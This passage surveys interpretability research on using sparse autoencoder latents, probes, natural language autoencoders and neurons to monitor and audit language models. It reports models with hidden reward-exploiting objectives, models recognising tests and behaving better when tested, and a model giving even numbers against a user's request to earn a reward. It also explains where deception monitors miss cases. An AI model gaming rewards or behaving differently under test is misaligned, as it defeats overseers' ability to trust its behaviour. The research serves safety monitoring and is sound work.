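A company that has labelled examples can instead train an ordinary probe on the activations, without a dictionary. Most comparisons of the two approaches use the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

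*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data. On Gemma-2-9B, this was an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

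SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token, but fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

The researchers had also expected latents to help when test data differ from training data, but on eight such tasks, ordinary logistic regression generally did better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

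Smith and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on a concept closer to safety, harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The results were:

- An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data.
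- No single latent could separate even the training data.
- Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Detectors that use latents and detectors that use raw activations perform more similarly on deception itself, mainly because both do badly. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained detectors on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie by Gemma-2-27B. The table gives results for logistic regression on the raw activations and on the latents.

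| Kind of lie | AUC, activations | AUC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

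Recall was lower with latents for every kind of lie. But the researchers used a fixed cutoff and did not compare false alarms, so the latent-based detector may have raised fewer alarms overall, both true and false. The larger problem was that detectors trained on some kinds of lie failed on others. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question, had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.92 with or without latents.

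Plain probes have also improved with more data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, and the probes outperformed monitors that read an AI agent's actions as text.

### How much of the gap these failures explain

Smith and colleagues traced part of the gap to information that the dictionary discards. On the new jailbreaks, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUC 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations. Absorption is an unlikely cause of this loss, because an absorbing latent still writes the general direction and a probe on the reconstruction can find it. Missing latents are a better explanation. The loss was only 0.002 on test data that resembled the training data, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown it.

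Kantamneni and colleagues traced another part to individual latents. They first suspected that SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents, so they used a language model to identify these and removed them. This raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than altering the data had lowered it. The "living room" latent doesn't fire in French, which is a gap in recall that a split by language could explain. Absorption could also explain it, but the test doesn't show whether another latent fired instead.

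If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should do much better than older designs. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against absorption being the main cause, because their probes combined 16 latents and could make up for some gaps.

Smith and colleagues offer several guesses about the rest of the gap. The SAE may learn the relevant concepts badly or miss some of them, its latents may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They suspect a mixture. None of these comparisons measured absorption for harmful intent or deception, so absorption's share of the gap is unknown.

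There may also be no general "deception" feature for a latent to represent. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) trained plain probes on Gemma 2 9B using many descriptions of honesty and dishonesty, and tested them on ten deception datasets. A generic probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe for all ten reached 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is optimistic, because those probes were chosen after seeing the results. Still, the results suggest that models represent different kinds of deception differently. If so, some of the cases a "deception" latent misses are not due to absorption, which requires a parent feature, and a better training objective would not fix them. Whatever the cause of the misses, an inactive latent would not show that deception is absent.

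### What latents offer

The best argument for latents is that they need no labelled examples of the danger, whereas a company can't train a probe on a kind of misbehaviour it hasn't thought of. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, therefore used latents to detect any unusual answer. They grouped safe answers into clusters with similar latent activations, then flagged any new answer that didn't fit the nearest cluster. A simple version measures how far the new answer is from the cluster's centre, using the latents that fire most often on safe answers. A learned version adjusts the SAE for each cluster and measures how badly the adjusted SAE reconstructs the new answer.

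On harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks, the two versions had average AUCs of 0.904 and 0.909 across five models with at least 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored 0.972 to 0.993. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where the learned version caught 45% to 72% of unsafe cases and the probe caught at least 90%. The dictionary may also contribute little to these scores, since two standard outlier-detection methods scored 0.893 and 0.903 on the raw activations.

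Unusual answers are often harmless. When the researchers added two new sources of harmless text, the simple version's AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and on three of six models it tended to rank harmless answers as more suspicious than unsafe ones. After they adjusted the scores within each cluster using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, the learned version reached 0.976 to 0.990 and beat the supervised probe on all six models. This is the clearest recent case of latents beating a probe, and it shows that a detector built from latents can adapt with very few labels. However, the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test data, so the result is weaker evidence about unforeseen dangers.

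Pooling many latents should also reduce the harm from absorption, because the more specific latent still fires when the general one doesn't. This works only if the pool includes the specific latent. The simple version above would probably leave out a latent for a rare kind of deception, since it keeps only latents that fire often on safe answers.

Pooled latents can also separate two groups of answers for the wrong reason. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model 149 prompts that invited insider trading. As a group, the model's latents distinguished answers that made the trade from refusals. But the individual latents that differed most were for concepts such as securities regulation, financial transactions and quantity fields in data. The latents may have detected that an answer contained a trade, rather than that the model was doing something wrong.

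People can read latents one at a time, which makes them good for finding such shortcuts. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmful and harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the detectors above, so the plain probe benefited from the dictionary too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. By majority vote of three language models, 25% of the labels were wrong, and on those examples the latent was more accurate than logistic regression. They later found the same errors with an ordinary probe, so the dictionary was convenient but not essential for finding them.

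### Checks before accepting either claim

The reviewer deciding on the "deception" monitor can ask for six things:

1. A stated scope. The claim should name the kinds of deception it covers, the model, the threshold for an alarm and the expected rate of false alarms.
2. Recall on each kind, with the threshold set in advance on honest transcripts. A high AUC is not enough. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979, which caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.
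3. False alarms on honest transcripts about related topics. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common deception is. In the invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, and the latent would raise 900 correct alarms and 990 false ones.
4. The same transcripts in other words, formats and languages. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, found in all 27 SAEs they tested that adding irrelevant context or a new format changed the latents' activations more consistently than small edits did. Some requests that a safety classifier built on latents had judged correctly got the wrong verdict in at least two of ten such variants.
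5. A plain probe trained and tested on the same data, at the same false-alarm rate. If it catches kinds of deception that the latent misses, the monitor should use the probe, alone or alongside the latent.
6. For an absence claim, enough positive examples from the setting in question. If the latent catches 300 out of 300 deceptions of one kind, its miss rate for that kind is probably below 1%. If nobody has seen it catch that kind of deception in that setting, its silence there should count for nothing.

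A latent may reliably detect some kinds of deception but not others. The reviewer can then accept a narrower claim, such as "we found no false statements about money in these transcripts, using a monitor that misses fewer than 1% of such statements".

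## Auditing, steering and tracing circuits with latents

Researchers also use latents to explain how a model reaches an answer, to change its behaviour and to look for hidden problems before release. Some of these uses need much less recall than a monitor does. An auditor who finds one latent that leads her to a hidden objective has succeeded, even if that latent fails to activate in half the cases where it should. But as with a monitor, a latent can be inactive when the concept is present, so a claim that a model does *not* use a concept, or no longer has it, can be wrong.

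### One mechanism that looks like many

A circuit is a chain of parts inside a model that together produce a behaviour. To trace one with an SAE, researchers run the model on a prompt, estimate how strongly each active latent affects later latents and the answer, and keep the strongest links. They use the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, to infer the steps the model takes.

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes it harder to describe circuits in terms of latents. Suppose a model finds first letters by one general mechanism, in which a later layer reads the "starts with S" direction, *s*, and raises the score of the answer "S". Let *w* be the direction for everything else about the word "short", with *s* and *w* perpendicular and of length one. On "silver", the "starts with S" latent fires at 1 and writes *s*. On "short", that latent is silent, while the "short" latent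 fires at 1 and writes *w* + *s*. Each latent's effect on the mechanism is its activation times the amount of *s* in its decoder column:

$$\text{silver: } 1\times(s\cdot s)=1 \qquad\qquad \text{short: } 1\times\big((w+s)\cdot s\big)=1$$

The mechanism receives the same input for "silver" and "short", but the graph for "silver" shows a link from the "starts with S" latent, while the graph for "short" shows a link from the "short" latent. An analyst could easily conclude that the model applies a rule to "silver" and has memorised the first letter of "short". If 20 of 100 S words have absorbing latents of their own, the graphs will appear to show 21 mechanisms when there is only one.

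Averaging over prompts hides the problem instead. Over those 100 words, the average effect is 0.80 for the "starts with S" latent and 0.01 for each absorbing latent. A researcher who keeps only latents with an average effect above 0.05 gets a circuit of one latent, which fails on 20 words for no visible reason.

Comparing directions is a better test than comparing latents. The researcher can remove only the *s* component from each latent's contribution, as in the second ablation on "short", and check whether the model can still identify the first letter of each word. If it fails on both, both words depend on the same direction, and a single mechanism is the more likely explanation. This test requires a reliable estimate of *s*, which usually comes from a probe and therefore needs labeled data.

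Merged latents cause the opposite mistake. If "dog" and "leash" share a latent, two separate mechanisms will seem to start from the same place. Similarly, a "black poodle" latent hides whether the network handles colour and breed separately.

### Steering and erasing

To steer a model, researchers add a latent's direction to the activation or change how strongly the latent fires. To erase a concept, they set its latent to zero. They then infer from the model's behaviour whether it uses the concept or whether the concept is gone.

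The table shows the activation on the word "short" after several interventions, in the absorbing dictionary above and in a faithful one whose latents write *s* and *w* separately.

| Intervention | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| None | $s + w$ | $s + w$ |
| Switch off "starts with S" | $w$ | $s + w$ |
| Switch off "short" | $s$ | $0$ |
| Double "starts with S" | $2s + w$ | $s + w$ |
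| Set "starts with S" to 1 | $s + w$ | $2s + w$ |

In the absorbing dictionary, switching off the parent latent, "starts with S", doesn't affect how the model spells "short". A researcher who had seen the same erasure work on "silver" might conclude that the model doesn't need the "starts with S" direction for "short". Switching off the child latent, "short", also removes the parent's direction, so the resulting spelling mistake would wrongly suggest that the model works out the first letter from the word's meaning.

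Under partial absorption, switching off the parent latent removes only part of the parent's direction. In the toy experiment where the parent's strength varied, 78% of the direction would remain. Splitting also leaves part of the concept in place, because switching off the latent for lowercase "l" does not switch off the one for capital "L".

The proportions are much more uneven for the real "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B, which has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe. If it fires at 50 (an invented figure), it adds 6 units along the probe's direction and about 49.6 units perpendicular to it. Switching it off to erase the first letter would therefore remove a vector with only 1.4% of its squared length along the probe's direction.

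Adding a parent latent's decoder column is safer than changing when the latent fires, because absorption leaves that column correct. Adding a child's column is riskier, because steering a model towards "short" with *w* + *s* also pushes it towards words that start with S. But hedging distorts the parent's own column, so adding the hedged "dog" latent from the earlier example at a strength of 10 also adds 2.9 units of "poodle".

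For erasing, researchers can remove the direction from the whole activation *x* instead of switching off a latent:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot s)\,s$$

This turns *s* + *w* into *w*, regardless of which latent contributed *s*. It also removes a little of every other feature that overlaps with *s*, and it works only as well as the estimate of *s*.

A dictionary may also have no latent for part of a concept, which leaves that part in the reconstruction error. If researchers add the error back, as in the ablations on "short", that part remains even when they switch off every relevant latent. To show that they have erased a concept, researchers therefore need to test each of its subtypes and train a new probe on the edited activations.

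Choosing a latent by its label is also risky, because latents with similar labels can have different effects. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five latents with similar descriptions, in which suppressing only one latent per group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three latents all seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promoted, but the examples that activated one of them most strongly were not specifically about blue. Failing to steer a model with one plausible latent is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. The researchers picked groups with this property, so the result doesn't show how often labels are misleading.

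### Hidden objectives and test awareness

The best-known success for latents in an audit was a blind exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four other teams, who weren't told this, had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could inspect the model and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective, with SAEs among their tools. The fourth could only use the model through its ordinary interface, and failed. In a later, non-blind comparison of eight techniques, analysis of the training data and of SAE latents worked best.

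The conclusion could be confirmed directly, because the first group had trained the objective into the model. It is harder to judge how much the SAE contributed, because the teams that could use one also had the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a relevant later experiment. The model had learned its objective partly from synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Automated auditors succeeded with an SAE whose training data included these documents and failed with one whose training data did not. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by finding documents that revealed the objective.

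Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a version of the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor and an SAE trained only on general data. The SAE did not reliably raise the agent's success rate in any condition they tested. It had latents for individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

Absorption or splitting would produce this pattern, with the child latents present and the parent missing. But the general idea was probably also rare in the SAE's training data, and the researchers favour this simpler explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, one could train a probe for reward-model bias and check whether the chocolate latent writes part of the probe's direction. Outside researchers could try this on Anthropic's open-source replication of the model from the 2025 exercise.

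Audits also look for signs that a model can detect when it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in Anthropic's misalignment tests, and the company's interpretability team investigated whether this was partly because the model detected that they were tests. The team found that latents for fake or suspicious content had become more active on such tests during training. When the team suppressed the model's representations of being tested, misbehaviour increased. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says this work influenced his team's direction.

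The suppression experiment is much better evidence than the labels on the latents, because suppression changed what the model did. The conclusion could still be wrong if a suppressed direction contains part of a more general concept. For example, a direction for "this scenario is fake" might include some general caution, and a model with less caution would misbehave more whether or not it had recognised the test. Suppressing random directions for comparison would rule out general damage to the model but not this overlap.

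For the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors made steering vectors for test awareness without using a dictionary. They subtracted the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a matching prompt that announced a test. This avoids absorption, but each vector also includes anything else that differs between the two prompts.

### Describing activations in words

Someone who uses an SAE has to work out what each latent means, usually by reading examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, gives this as a drawback of SAEs and attribution graphs, which "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of active latents with a paragraph of text. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study:

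1. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, $\hat{h}(z)$.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make $\|h-\hat{h}(z)\|_2^2$ small, while ordinary training teaches the reconstructor to make better estimates from them.

This error can be low even if the text is unreadable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far in its writing. The share of variance explained rose from 30–40% after training on the summaries to 60–80% after the full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this share only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their meaning rather than in a hidden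 code.

In the rerun of the auditing exercise, agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data, though they did not find significantly more of the individual biases. The NLA had some advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, which already contained some information about the fictional study, while the SAE learned only from general data. A company auditing its own model could give an NLA the same advantage. The layer also mattered, because the explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

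Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and in related experiments. Some of the conclusions have more support than others from evidence outside the NLA descriptions.

| Conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | Training data with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language |
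| It reported its own answer, 491, after a rigged tool returned 492 | An attribution graph in which an "ends in 91" latent outcompeted an "ends in 92" latent |
| It gave even numbers, against the user's request, because it knew they would earn a reward | More odd numbers after steering from "reward" towards "penalty" |
| It recognised some tests without saying so | Changes in the expected direction when researchers made tests more realistic or steered the model |

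The first conclusion has the strongest support, because the faulty training data exist regardless of what any interpretability tool shows. In the second case, SAE latents provided a check on another method. They are well suited to this because the conclusion depends on latents that fired, and absorption mostly affects latents that don't fire.

The researchers also concluded that the model had not planned to deceive anyone about the tool, because the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its answer and not before. But their own results on test awareness show that the absence of a description can be weak evidence. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of their descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where it never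 mentioned a test in writing. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention it.

An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so there is no width or L0 to choose and there are no dead latents. Its descriptions can include both "short" and "starts with S", but training could still produce a gap similar to absorption. The reconstructor is a language model that can presumably infer the first letter from the word "short", so adding "starts with S" to the description would hardly improve the reconstruction. Descriptions might therefore omit general concepts whenever a specific one implies them. This is a conjecture, but it could be tested the same way as for latents, by measuring recall on labelled subtypes.

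False statements are a more obvious problem. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not contain. Statements were right more often when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across several tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers could check only claims about the text the model was given. Nobody can check claims about what the model believes in the same way, so the outside evidence is important.

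### Reading neurons directly

Other researchers have returned to the model's own neurons. Like a latent, a neuron in an MLP layer (the part of a language model that processes each token separately) has a rule for when it fires and a fixed direction that it writes. But the model itself learned both, so there is no second network that could learn them wrongly.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the usual reason for training SAEs, arguing that researchers mistook other problems for superposition. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the final layer of InceptionV1, an older image model that supplied much of the early evidence. When he adopted later improvements in network design but kept the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts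 a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function. This estimate depends heavily on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This is a weak test because the comparison passages were random text. A description such as "deception" could pass even if the neuron fired equally on crime fiction.

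A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from silencing the neuron. As with latents, the strongest activations were the easiest to describe.

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" on both a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and a question about the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. It looks polysemantic if one considers only what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

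In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks without using labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

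Tracing circuits doesn't seem to require a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Neurons avoid the failures that come from training a dictionary. There is no reconstruction error to add back, and silencing a neuron removes something the model itself computed. But a general neuron could still fail to activate on specific cases where other neurons do. The model would be the cause, rather than the SAE's loss, but the gap would mislead anyone who trusted the neuron's label just as badly. Cammarata also describes something close to splitting, in which a neuron that covers many kinds of car in a small network is replaced by neurons for specific cars in a larger one.

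Erasing knowledge also remains difficult. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, because several paths lead to the same fact. They also examined published methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though the models scored worse on tests of it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

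Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction over the past year, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Its main focus used to be a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

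Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems, which the team has to investigate and explain, and the growing share of models' reasoning that never appears in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These are reasons to want useful results sooner, and they do not imply that SAEs have failed. As recently as June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variant. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which progress can be measured.

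The new priorities affect which failures matter. An investigator looking into a single incident can use an incomplete dictionary to find leads, then confirm them in the training data or with experiments. The team also wants to monitor models for misalignment that the models don't verbalize. For that purpose, a latent that fails to activate on one kind of deception is as dangerous as before.
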